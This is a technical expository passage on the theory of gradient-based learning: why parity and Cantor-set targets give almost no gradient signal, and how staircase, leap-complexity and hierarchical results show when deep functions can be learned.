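The squared signals for the 2ᵈ candidate parities sum to E[g²], so their average is E[g²]/2ᵈ. Changing the network changes g, but the squared signals still sum to E[g²], so a stronger signal for one parity leaves less for the others.

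In practice the learner estimates the gradient from n examples, which adds a random error with a variance of about E[g²]/n. The signal is as large as this error only when n is about 2ᵈ, so with 30 bits a single step needs about a billion examples. Taking many small steps on smaller batches does not help, because the learner needs roughly as many examples in total before the signal outweighs the accumulated noise. At one example per second, a billion examples take 34 years, and 40 bits would take about 35,000 years.

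The task is much easier if only a few bits matter. With 3 relevant bits among 50, there are 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 candidate parities, so the same argument gives about 20,000 examples. An ordinary network should need fewer, because the gradient for an input weight on bit i contains a factor xᵢ. If bit i is relevant, this factor cancels the xᵢ in the parity and leaves a parity of two of the other 49 bits, which has only 1,176 candidates. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives a conjectured requirement of order dᵏ⁻¹ steps on single examples for a parity of k bits among d, which is 2,500 here. It also cites a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient component and learns the task with batches of about that size.

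In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved a general form of the bound. If the candidate functions are mutually uncorrelated, the variance of the gradient across candidates is at most G²/N, where N is the number of candidates and G² limits the average squared gradient of the network's output. The proof works for any differentiable network, so adding layers or units can change G but not N. They also trained networks with one hidden layer of 10d ReLU units, more than enough to represent any parity of d bits. Accuracy fell as d grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance after a reasonable training time. The researchers saw no sign that local minima or saddle points caused the failures.

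### Averages and individual examples

Other methods learn parity easily. Write the bits as 0 and 1 again, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i matters and 0 if it doesn't. Each example is then an equation in which 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are three bits, the inputs 110 and 011 have odd parity, and the input 111 has even parity:

s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

The first and third equations give s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, which means the relevant bits are the first and third. This method, Gaussian elimination, needs only slightly more than 30 examples for 30 bits, and a person could do it with pencil and paper.

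Gradient descent cannot do the same because it averages over examples, and averaging loses the individual equations. In 1998 Michael Kearns described a class of learners with this limitation, called *statistical-query algorithms*. Each query returns the average of a chosen quantity over all examples, possibly with a small error, and the algorithm has no access to individual examples. Kearns proved that every such algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn some parity, unless the errors are exponentially small. Gradient descent on the expected loss fits this description because each gradient is an average.

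The proof needs some error in the answers, because an exact gradient would still contain the tiny term that depends on S. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on errors, which can take any form and may be far below machine precision. If the error is larger than the signal, the learner can follow exactly the same path for nearly all targets, so it cannot tell them apart. Single-precision numbers are accurate to about one part in 2²⁴, so rounding alone would hide a typical parity signal for inputs of about 48 bits or more. With fewer bits, the randomness of the sample hides it.

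Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, replaced arbitrary errors with random noise. They measured how similar the candidate functions are by a quantity called *cross-predictability*: pick two candidates at random, average their product over all inputs, square the result, and average over such pairs. For random parities of d bits this is 1/2ᵈ, and for three bits among 50 it is 1/19,600. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that the probability of a wrong answer after training is at least

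½ − (J/σ)(1/m + CP)^¼

where σ is the size of the noise, m the number of examples per step and CP the cross-predictability. J adds up the gradients that the network would receive if the labels were random. An error of ½ is no better than guessing. If the batches are very large and CP is tiny, the error stays close to ½ for any network of reasonable size and any starting weights.

With small batches, 1/m is large and the bound no longer excludes anything. Abbe and Sandon showed that SGD can in fact succeed in this case. With one example per step and specially constructed starting weights, it can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. The starting weights make the network carry out that algorithm as it trains. Nobody would train a network this way in practice, but the construction means that a proof that SGD fails has to restrict either the network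 or its starting weights.

### Why a fixed parity needs a separate proof

In their 2018 paper, Abbe and Sandon also trained a network with three hidden layers on images of 169 squares, each black or white at random. The label depended on whether the number of black squares was odd. The network fit its 1,000 training images but did no better than chance on new ones, although Gaussian elimination would have found the rule from fewer than 200 images.

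None of the bounds above explains this failure, because they average over many candidate functions and the target was one particular function, the parity of all the squares. A small average signal does not exclude a large one for a particular parity. For example, a program that always outputs the parity of all its inputs "learns" that function immediately. Kearns's theorem guarantees only that each algorithm has some parity it cannot learn, and that parity may differ between algorithms.

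If a network's starting weights are drawn the same way for every input, all parities of the same size are equally hard for it to learn, so a bound on the average applies to each of them. With 30 bits there are about 155 million parities of 15 bits, so each of them must be hard to learn. But there is only one parity of all 30 bits, so averaging gives no useful bound for it.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, solved this problem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The network starts from normally distributed weights and trains by perturbed gradient descent, which follows the exact gradient of the expected loss and adds random noise at each step. The loss is −E[f χ_S], known as the correlation loss. It is 0 for a network that outputs nothing and −1 for one that reproduces the parity. If k bits are relevant, k + 1 hidden units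 are enough to reach −1. The proof that training never gets there has four steps:

1. The gradient for a hidden unit depends on the correlation between the parity and a threshold function, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise.
2. If the unit's weights come from a normal distribution, the average square of this correlation is less than 6e^(−k/4).
3. The gradient is therefore negligible at nearly all parameter settings, and the added noise decides where the parameters go. They wander at random and almost never come across the rare settings where the gradient is large.
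4. A network with randomly wandering parameters almost never correlates with the parity, so the loss stays within e^(−k/18) of zero.

The result holds for each large parity individually, including the parity of all the bits. It holds with high probability as long as the width, the number of steps and the other settings are not exponentially large in k. The constants are loose, so for a network with 2,000 inputs, 2,001 hidden units and noise of standard deviation 0.01 that trains for a million steps, the theorem applies only to parities of at least 1,542 bits. In experiments, networks already fail at around 30 bits. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result only for a single ReLU unit. They did not prove a result for ordinary SGD, but conjectured that it has difficulty learning parity with a very broad class of networks.

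The gradient is large only in rare settings, such as when all of a unit's weights are equal. The unit then counts the ones in the input, which is what a network needs to do to compute the full parity. For 101 bits, equal weights give a correlation in step 1 of about 0.04, while random normal weights give a typical value below 0.00001. The starting weights can therefore determine whether a network learns. According to *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024), a network can efficiently learn the full parity if each starting weight is +1 or −1 at random, but not if enough normally distributed noise is added to these weights. The −1 weights do no harm because flipping the sign of a bit only changes the sign of the full parity. These starting weights suit the full parity in particular and give no such advantage for a parity of half the bits.

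### Ordinary SGD and unproved assumptions

Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, extended the argument to ordinary SGD, which has no added noise and uses one example per step. Their inputs are normally distributed and the target is sin(u·x), a wave that rises and falls along a direction u of length √d. On inputs made of bits, a parity is a function of this kind, with a suitable frequency. They measured how well the weights of a hidden unit line up with u by the cosine ρ of the angle between them, and showed that the expected gradient for the unit is at most

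(1 + √d) e^(−d(1 − ρ²)/2)

For a random direction, ρ is about 1/√d, so with d = 100 inputs the gradient is smaller than 10⁻²⁰. The weights then follow something close to a random walk, with no tendency to turn towards u.

For large enough d, the loss hardly changes for e^(d^⅓) steps, which is about 485 million for d = 8,000. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, correlation loss and a small learning rate. It holds even if the hidden units are sine waves, so that a single unit could match the target. Barzilai and Shamir have weaker bounds for deeper networks, which apply only if the random part of the gradient stays well spread over all directions during training.

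All these bounds are unconditional, meaning that their proofs restrict the learner instead of assuming that some other problem is hard. A bound on SGD for every network and all starting weights would need such an assumption, because Abbe and Sandon's construction implies that it would have to hold for every efficient algorithm. Researchers usually take these assumptions from cryptography. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted one assumption from complexity theory, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Bounds on learning that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, but the bounds in this section did not assume it.

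### Stalling without bad minima

A learner that makes no progress on parity is at an effective local minimum, but it need not be near a true one. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) studies tree tensor networks. Each node in such a network combines the outputs of the nodes below it using a function that is linear in each input separately, such as the product of two numbers. These networks can represent any logical formula that uses each input once, including the tree of XOR gates that computes parity, so Kearns's theorem applies to them.

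Furman and colleagues nevertheless proved that these networks have no poor local minima of the usual kind. For every target the network can represent, a parameter setting with the smallest weights among all settings that compute the same function is a global minimum if it is a local minimum. From any other setting that has not reached the target, there is a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. They checked the main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

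For parity, Furman and colleagues found an extremely flat saddle point instead, where the network gives "odd" and "even" a score of one half each, whatever the input. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), where n is the number of bits. For 32 bits the exponent is 17, so dividing the distance by ten divides this bound by 10¹⁷. At an ordinary saddle point the exponent is 2. They did not prove that training passes close to this point, so saddle points are only a plausible explanation of the slow learning. But the result shows that a landscape without poor minima can be just as hard for a local learner as one with them, and that any explanation of why networks learn well in practice must take into account what they are learning.

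### Targets that shallow networks cannot approximate at all

So far, the strength of the gradient signal has depended on the number of relevant bits. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) connect the missing signal to depth in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* They use the Cantor set, which is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on for n rounds. The task is to tell points in the remaining pieces from points in the gaps. A deep network can do this with few units by folding the pieces on top of one another, much like the tent map, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many.

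The difficulty of learning depends on which gaps the examples come from. A shallow network can classify a good share of the examples if many come from the large gaps of the early rounds, but a small shallow network does hardly better than guessing if all of them come from the last round. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that in the latter case, the gradient of a randomly initialised network is exactly zero with high probability, however deep the network is, if n is large enough relative to the network's size.

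After 30 rounds, the remaining pieces have a total length of (2/3)³⁰, or about 0.000005. Even 1,000 kinks scattered evenly over the interval would probably all miss them, leaving the network's output a straight line on each piece. Within a piece from the second-to-last round, one class lies in the two outer thirds and the other in the middle third. A straight line has the same average over the outer thirds as over the middle third, so the two classes' contributions to the gradient cancel.

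They trained networks on a two-dimensional version with five rounds and 50,000 examples. Deeper networks did better than shallow ones when the examples came evenly from all rounds, and wide five-layer networks made almost no errors. Accuracy dropped sharply as more of the examples came from the late rounds. For the Sierpinski triangle, another shape they tried, the choice of gaps made no difference once the network was wide enough. They conjectured that if shallow networks can do no better than chance on a task, gradient-based training of deep networks also fails on it.

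Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved part of this conjecture. They say that a class of networks *weakly approximates* a target if some network in the class beats the trivial answer by a margin that shrinks no faster than polynomially as the problem size grows. They showed that gradient descent can learn a target with a deep network only if ReLU networks with two hidden layers can weakly approximate it.

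The proof again uses the average of the target times g. Near standard starting weights, g is a fairly smooth function of the input, and a wide shallow network can approximate any smooth function of a few inputs. So a target that correlates with g also correlates with some shallow network. If no shallow network correlates with the target, the gradient carries almost no signal, and this remains true for a polynomial number of steps.

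Telgarsky's sawtooth fails the condition. Malach and colleagues turned it into a yes-or-no function with 2ⁿ teeth, which a network with n layers can represent. For n = 100, a network with ten layers of 50 units improves on the trivial answer by less than one ten-millionth. Gradient descent therefore cannot learn the function, even with a network deep enough to compute it. Rescaling the gradient would not help in practice, because a real computer would round it to zero.

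The theorem has a narrow scope. The number of inputs stays fixed while the target gets deeper, and the shallow networks may have a width that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The deep network needs a smooth non-linear function, and training must follow the exact gradient, so the theorem does not cover SGD. The targets that violate the condition also have exponentially steep slopes. Malach and colleagues found a related result for statistical-query algorithms without these restrictions. These algorithms can learn a class of functions slightly better than chance if and only if weighted sums of a manageable number of fixed features can approximate every function in the class slightly better than chance.

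### Whether the deepest abstractions are the hardest to find

These results support a limited version of the Abstractions Harder Hypothesis. If a concept is so deep that a shallow computation gives no hint of it, a learner that follows the gradient will probably never find it. Bengio's proposed remedy, guidance from a teacher, also fits this case better than it fits a saddle point. A teacher can point out the relevant bits, which supplies information that the gradient lacks and that a better learning rule or spare neurons cannot provide.

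These functions are hard to learn because the target has almost no correlation with anything that the network computes at the start or could compute after a small change, not because computing them takes many steps. Great depth can cause this lack of correlation, but so can dependence on many inputs at once, even in a shallow function. One hidden layer can compute parity, and a single sine unit can compute Barzilai and Shamir's target, yet both are as hard for gradient descent as the sawtooth. Parity also shows that a shallow network's ability to approximate a function, or even represent it exactly, does not ensure that gradient descent can learn it.

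Natural concepts are also probably not like this. In their 2018 paper, Abbe and Sandon gave the example that the objects in a photograph correlate with whether it shows an outdoor scene, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network probably correlates a little with the colour of that pixel, which gives training a signal to start from. They stated this as a belief and did not measure it, but it fits the observation by Malach and Shalev-Shwartz that on real data shallower networks are usually good, though not as good as deeper ones. It also fits Favero's result that, for data generated by a hierarchical grammar, the number of examples needed to learn the grammar grows only polynomially with the size of the data.

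A task can also look like parity but be easy to learn. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained a transformer to memorise the connections in a large graph, in which many separate paths lead away from a central node, and to write out the path to some of the endpoints. For a new endpoint, the model has to choose the right path at the first step, which seems to require tracing the whole path backwards. The researchers expected learning time to grow exponentially with path length, because training did not reward partial progress, but the model succeeded even on very large graphs. Its internal representation placed nodes that are close in the graph close together, which turned a long chain of steps into roughly one. The depth of the target therefore depended on how the model represented the graph.

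The theorems also leave out many functions that need depth to approximate accurately but that a shallow network can partly approximate. Malach and colleagues note that Eldan and Shamir's function of the distance from the origin seems to be one of them, and that nobody knew whether deeper networks could learn it to high accuracy. Most concepts people call abstract are probably in this class too. A learner gets some signal from such functions at the start, and the question is whether each partial success makes the next step easier to find, as it does for the staircase functions that theorists constructed for this purpose.

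## Layered functions that gradient descent can learn

In its general form, the Abstractions Harder Hypothesis predicts that functions become harder for gradient descent as their target depth grows. Parity and the fine sawtooth are poor tests of this prediction, because they give almost no gradient signal until the learner has nearly the whole answer. Other deep functions give a signal at every stage. If the lowest level correlates with the final answer, a learner can find that level first, and the next may then be just as easy. Since 2020, theorists have proved that gradient-based training can learn several families of such functions, including some whose target depth grows with the size of the input.

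### Staircase functions

Consider two targets on d inputs, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

- x₁x₂x₃
- x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The learner does not know which three inputs matter. At the start of training, when the network's output is close to zero, the signal for a hidden unit's weight wᵢ is the average of the target times xᵢ times the slope of the unit's function. Suppose the unit computes eᶻ, where z is the weighted sum of its inputs. The slope is then also eᶻ, and the average of eᶻ times a product of inputs is roughly the product of the matching weights. For instance, x₂x₃eᶻ averages about w₂w₃. Up to a common factor, the signals are:

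| Weight | Signal from x₁x₂x₃ | Signal from x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | w₂w₃ | 1 + w₂ + w₂w₃ |
| w₂ | w₁w₃ | w₁ + w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ |
| w₃ | w₁w₂ | w₁w₂ + w₁w₃ + w₁w₂w₃ |

With 10,000 inputs, a typical starting weight is 0.01. The first target gives each of the three weights a signal of about 0.0001. The noise from a single example is of order 1, so the signal stands out after about 1/0.0001², or 100 million, examples.

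The second target gives w₁ a signal of about 1, so this weight starts to grow immediately. Each term the network learns then strengthens the signal for the next one. By the time w₁ reaches 0.5, the main part of the signal for w₂ has risen from 0.01 to 0.5. Once w₂ has also reached 0.5, the main part of the signal for w₃ has risen from 0.0001 to 0.25.

In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) tested this on functions of 30 inputs. A five-layer residual network learned a ten-step staircase almost perfectly, picking up its terms from shortest to longest until it reached the last one, a product of ten inputs. With the same settings, the network learned nothing useful when the target was that product alone.

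They also proved that a network can learn any function with the staircase property in polynomial time. A function has this property if every term with two or more inputs contains another term of the function with exactly one input fewer. The network in the proof uses square activations instead of ReLUs and is trained one unit at a time, layer by layer.

### Leap complexity

Some functions have steps of different sizes. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures the largest step by *leap complexity*. For a given ordering of the target's terms, each term adds some number of inputs that no earlier term contains. The leap complexity is the largest of these numbers, for the ordering that makes it as small as possible. The staircase above has a leap of 1, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. The function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, because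 its last term adds x₄, x₅, x₆ and x₇.

If the target depends on a fixed number of the d inputs and has leap L, they conjecture that SGD with a new example at each step needs about

d^max(L − 1, 1)

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Each step requires about d operations per unit, so the total time is of order d^max(L, 2). With 100 inputs, a leap of 1 or 2 takes about 100 steps, a leap of 3 about 10,000, and a leap of 5 about 100 million. The conjecture covers fully connected networks whose random starting weights favour no direction, and it excludes a negligible set of exceptional targets. Abbe and his co-authors proved a version for networks with one hidden layer, normally distributed inputs and a particular class of targets, with the two layers trained separately.

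They also trained both layers of such a network together on a target with leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. The loss stayed level for a long time before each drop, as the network moved from one saddle point to the next.

Adding an intermediate term to the target can greatly shorten training. With 100 inputs, learning the product of eight of them would take about 100⁷ (a hundred trillion) steps. If the target also contains the product of the first four, the leap falls from 8 to 4 and training takes about 100³ (a million) steps.

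Leap complexity also applies to more ordinary functions. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that a sum of two ReLU units has a leap of 2. Training first finds the direction halfway between the two units, which has a strong signal, and then separates them.

The exponents hold for plain SGD. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple modifications of SGD can learn such targets from far fewer examples. Like an effective local minimum, a leap is therefore an obstacle for a particular training procedure.

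### Staircases that need many layers

A staircase over a few inputs does not need a deep network, so the results above show only that gradient descent can learn long products. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, studied functions that do need depth. Their simplest example for eight inputs is a weighted sum of three levels:

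- x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

Each term is the product of two terms from the level below. With 1,024 inputs there are ten levels, each weighted to account for a tenth of the function's variance.

They proved that a network with one layer more than the number of levels can learn these functions in polynomial time if it is trained layer by layer. They also proved that a network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width, smooth units and weights that are not too large cannot approximate them well when the number of inputs is large. Its root-mean-square error is at least 1/4, on a target whose root-mean-square size is 1.

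Depth helps by keeping the search small. Once a network with 1,024 inputs has found the 512 pairs at the first level, it needs to test only products of two features drawn from the inputs and the pairs to find the second level. There are about 1.2 million such products, compared with about 45 billion ways to choose four inputs directly.

This is a counterexample to the general form of the hypothesis, because training by small steps finds the function even though its depth grows with the input and a shallow network cannot compute it. It also agrees with the finding by Malach and colleagues that gradient descent can learn only what shallow networks can partly approximate, since a shallow network can learn the first level.

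Dandi and Pesce's team worked with normally distributed inputs and found a different benefit of depth. One of their targets has three stages:

1. Compute √d different weighted sums of the d inputs.
2. Apply a cubic polynomial to each sum, and combine the results into a single number.
3. Pass that number through tanh.

With d inputs, a method with fixed features needs about d² examples to do better than guessing. A network with one hidden layer can find the weighted sums from about d^1.5 examples and then fit a cubic approximation, but it needs about d³ examples to improve further. A network with a second hidden layer can also learn the single number from about d^1.5 examples, and then it only has to fit a curve in one variable. For 10,000 inputs, d^1.5 is a million and d³ is a trillion.

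Dandi and colleagues proved this for two hidden layers trained one after the other, with a specially rescaled gradient step for the second. For deeper targets, they proved only that a layer can recover its feature if the layer below is already perfect. In their simulations, ordinary training of all layers together seemed to work by the same mechanism. The proof requires each stage to have a detectable low-order part. The sign of the product of three of the single numbers does not meet this requirement, because its top stage is a parity.

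In *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods*, Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a quadratic function of √d quadratic features. They estimate that a layered method needs about d^2.5 examples and a method with fixed features needs about d⁴, but the estimate depends on a recovery step that they conjecture and have not proved.

### Higher layers that correct lower ones

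Most of these proofs train one layer at a time and then freeze it. This can fail because a lower layer may try to fit parts of the target that it should leave to the layers above. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, illustrate the problem with the target

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the lower layers would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a higher layer would then add x₃² and square the result. But the lower layers can only represent polynomials of degree four, and the best such fit to the whole target is usually different. For example, it might be (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which wrongly includes x₃. If the lower layers stop training then, every later layer builds on the wrong feature.

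If all the layers continue to train together, the higher ones gradually learn the large squared term. The network's remaining error then no longer contains that term, so the lower layers drop x₃ and return to x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li call this *backward feature correction*.

They proved that a variant of SGD can use this process to learn certain deep networks of quadratic units in polynomial time. Kernel methods, which use fixed features, need more than polynomial time on the same targets. The target must come from a network similar to the learner, and each level must contribute much less to the output than the level below it. The number of layers must also grow more slowly than log log d. For a million inputs, log log d is only about 4 (with base-2 logarithms), so the theorem gives little information about targets with dozens of levels.

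Allen-Zhu and Li also observed the correction in the image-recognition network AlexNet. They trained only the first layer for 80 passes through the data, by which point its features had stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers, the first layer's features improved again. The first layer could learn better features, but it had stalled because the other layers weren't being trained.

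Theorems about layer-by-layer training may therefore underestimate what ordinary training can learn, but they are much easier to prove, because fitting one layer on top of fixed features is often a problem with a single minimum.

### Signals that come from the data

A staircase function contains a term for every level, but in most classification tasks the learner gets only a label. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) showed that the structure of the data can make up for the missing terms.

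A random hierarchy model generates data from the top down, much as a grammar generates sentences. It replaces a label with s symbols, using one of m rules for that label, then replaces each of those symbols in the same way. After L levels, the result is a string of sᴸ symbols. The training data include the string and the label, but not the symbols in between.

Ren et al. train a convolutional network from the bottom up. Two groups of symbols are synonyms if they come from the same parent symbol, and synonyms must give the same probability for each label. The first layer learns to predict the label from the first group of symbols in the string. Synonyms therefore get nearly the same output, which can stand in for the missing parent symbol. The next layer repeats the process one level up.

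For this to work, groups with different parents have to predict the label differently. With randomly chosen rules, the difference at level l is about m^(−l/2), which shrinks with depth, so learning takes about mᴸ examples, apart from smaller factors. If each symbol has four rules and produces two symbols, four levels give a string of 16 symbols and require about 4⁴ = 256 examples. A shallow network is conjectured to need 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion.

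In this example, each extra level halves the signal but doubles the length of the string, so the number of training examples needed grows only as the square of the length. The proof assumes that each group has only one possible parent and that the network's design already matches the size of the groups. Ren and colleagues verified the condition on the signal only for randomly drawn rules, though they expect it to hold unless someone chooses the rules to defeat the learner.

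### Labels for every level

A teacher can also supply the intermediate signals. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, Daniely (2026) considers a learner that receives many labels for each example. The first-level labels are simple functions of the input, such as "this pixel is red" in a picture. Each higher-level label is a simple function of labels from the level below, such as "curved line" or "dark region" at the second level and "leaf" at the third. A function is simple here if it is the sign of a low-degree polynomial. The learner is not given the level of each label.

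Daniely trains a residual network one block at a time. Each block has random inner weights that never change and outer weights that start at zero. Training the outer weights is a problem with a single minimum, so poor local minima cannot occur. The proof has three steps:

1. The first block learns the first-level labels.
2. Further blocks make the network more confident about these labels, until its outputs are close to +1 and −1.
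3. The second-level labels are now simple functions of the network's outputs, so the next block can learn them, and the process repeats.

Earlier results covered targets whose depth grows at most logarithmically with the input size. Here the depth can grow polynomially, because any circuit of polynomial size can be one of the labels if the other labels reveal its intermediate steps. The number of examples is also polynomial but can be enormous. If each label is a polynomial threshold of degree 2, the bound on the number of examples grows with at least the fifth power of the number of labels, so 1,000 labels contribute a factor of 10¹⁵.

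Daniely also explains where such labels might come from. He models a brain as a circuit with several levels, in which each neuron depends on a few neurons one level down. The final output could be as complicated as a cryptographic function, which a learner probably could not learn from examples of inputs and answers alone. Daniely assumes that the brain's owner can also give extra labels, such as whether a picture contains wheels, windows or curves, and he models each one as a majority vote among k randomly chosen neurons on one level. He proves that with enough of these extra labels, all the labels together almost certainly form a hierarchy that his network can learn.

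The teacher must provide on the order of k²d log N labels per level, where k is the number of neurons in each vote, d is the number of neurons per level and N is the number of possible inputs. For 100 neurons, votes among three of them and 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, this is about 62,000 labels per level, leaving out constants and smaller factors. The network must also see all the labels on every training example. Daniely acknowledges in a footnote that a real example usually comes with only one of its labels. A photograph labelled "dog" is not usually also labelled "animal". He suggests that the internet provides labels at many levels of difficulty and that this partly explains the success of large models, but he does not test the idea.

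This theorem is closer to supporting Bengio's position than to refuting it. It shows that gradient-based training can learn very deep functions, but such training probably could not learn the same functions without the extra labels, which correspond to the hints from other people in Bengio's account.

### A criterion for learnable hierarchies

These results share a condition that Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) call *low-degree compositionality* in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*. On their account, deep learning is efficient if the target consists of stages and each stage has a low-degree correlation with the label once the network has learned the earlier stages. A low-degree correlation involves only one or two of the network's current features at a time.

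Low-degree compositionality is a stricter condition than the compositional sparsity of Poggio and his colleagues. Eight-bit parity is compositionally sparse, but it does not have low-degree compositionality because the XOR of its first two bits has no correlation with the parity of all eight.

The criterion comes from a simplified model of training. At each layer, the model multiplies the label by every pair of current features and averages over the examples. It keeps the combinations with the strongest averages and passes them through random non-linear units to produce the next layer's features. A combination becomes detectable when its average rises above the sampling noise, which depends on how many independent directions the current features have. When data or training time was limited, this procedure separated animals from vehicles in the CIFAR-10 photographs better than layer-by-layer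 gradient descent did, so photographs do contain useful correlations of this kind.

A strictly forward procedure can still miss features that joint training would find. Take the target x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ on inputs of +1 and −1. The average of the target times x₂x₃ is zero, so the pair can't be detected this way. If the network has already learned x₁, it can multiply by x₁ as well, and the average becomes 1. In *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling*, Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) used the equations of backpropagation to derive a similar effect, in which the upper layers' response changes which features the lower layers can detect. Adding this feedback improved accuracy on the same photographs for networks of equal width.

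There are also reasons to expect that many hierarchies fail the criterion. *Noise Sensitivity and Learning Lower Bounds for Hierarchical Functions* (Li and Mossel, 2025) studies trees of non-linear functions whose inputs are independent of one another. Suppose each function in the tree outputs the majority of its three inputs. An input has a correlation of 1/2 with the majority of its group, and this correlation halves again at each further level. In a tree with ten levels, each of the 59,049 inputs has a correlation of only about 0.001 with the final output, so detecting the influence of one input takes about a million examples.

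Li and Mossel proved that a related loss of signal is typical, and not a feature of a few carefully chosen functions. They compared a function's output on an input with its output on a slightly altered copy. If the altered copy has a correlation of ρ with the original at one level, the correlation at the next level is at most

(1 − ε)ρ + ερ²

where ε measures how far each function is from linear. For the majority of three, ε is 1/4. Starting from ρ = 0.9, the bound falls to 0.46 after ten levels and 0.05 after twenty. A function this sensitive has almost no correlation with any polynomial of low degree. They conclude that the cost of learning such a function by noisy gradient descent grows exponentially with its depth.

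This sounds like Bengio's hypothesis, but the number of inputs also grows exponentially with the depth of a tree. The resources needed for learning can therefore remain polynomial in the number of inputs, as they do in the bound for functions like the majority. They grow faster than any polynomial if the functions have no linear part, as with XOR. These results also depend on the inputs being independent. In a random hierarchy model, all the symbols descend from the label and carry some information about it. Li and Mossel note that the positive results for this type of data cover cases where enough of that information survives.

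### Whether natural data meets the condition

The evidence from natural data comes mainly from image recognition. Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks of 16 different depths on CIFAR images. On CIFAR-10, two hidden layers were enough to classify more than 75% of the images correctly, and going from seven layers to eight added less than one percentage point. We would expect this if the easier levels give a strong signal of their own. Abbe and colleagues also point to earlier experiments on natural data sets, in which simple networks first learned a linear classifier and then gradually improved on it.

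These results make it unlikely that image recognition resembles parity. But they are weak evidence about high-level abstractions, because a task that a network with two hidden layers gets mostly right may not have much target depth. Researchers also tend to use benchmarks on which neural networks make progress, and these would rarely include concepts without intermediate signals. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, describes extending exact staircase results to the non-linear networks used in practice as an open problem.

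A network can also reach a low loss without finding the levels of a hierarchy. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce a single image, such as a skull or a butterfly, from its pixel coordinates. They already had networks with clean, reusable parts for these images, from a website where people bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. Networks trained by gradient descent can match such images closely, but their internal features are usually fragmented.

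Do's team measured this by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. The share of weights that passed this test peaked at a particular depth for each image and dropped quickly with more or fewer layers. The share also depended on which connections remained after pruning (removing units or weights). The team's pruning method, which removes units that duplicate others, produced some compositional structure, while three standard methods left none at the same number of weights.

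The test is indirect, and training small networks to memorise one picture each is far from ordinary learning. Still, the result suggests that training may find a different solution with an equally low loss, even when the theorems' conditions for reaching a layered solution hold. The theorems do not rule this out. By the definition used here, a learner with such a solution is not at an effective local minimum, because no clearly better loss exists on its task. It may still have failed to form the abstraction in Bengio's sense.

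A person learning alone would have to get these signals from the world or from their other goals. Some abstractions probably have such signals. For example, someone who has never heard of the integral still has reasons to learn about areas and sums. But an intermediate idea that is useless until the last step is in place gives no such signal, and the learner would need someone else to point it out. None of these studies estimates how many human concepts depend on ideas like that.

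## Many-step reasoning inside one pass of a language model

The theorems about staircases and hierarchies apply to networks and data that theorists chose to make a proof possible. Several groups have tested the effect of target depth more directly by training the same transformer on questions that need two, three, four or more steps.

The layers of a transformer update a list of numbers for each token, which starts out as the token's embedding. A single pass is one run through the layers, which predicts the next token. A layer can use only what lower layers have already computed, so the number of layers limits how many steps can build on one another in a single pass. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, because every token it writes becomes input for a new pass.

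### Questions with several hops

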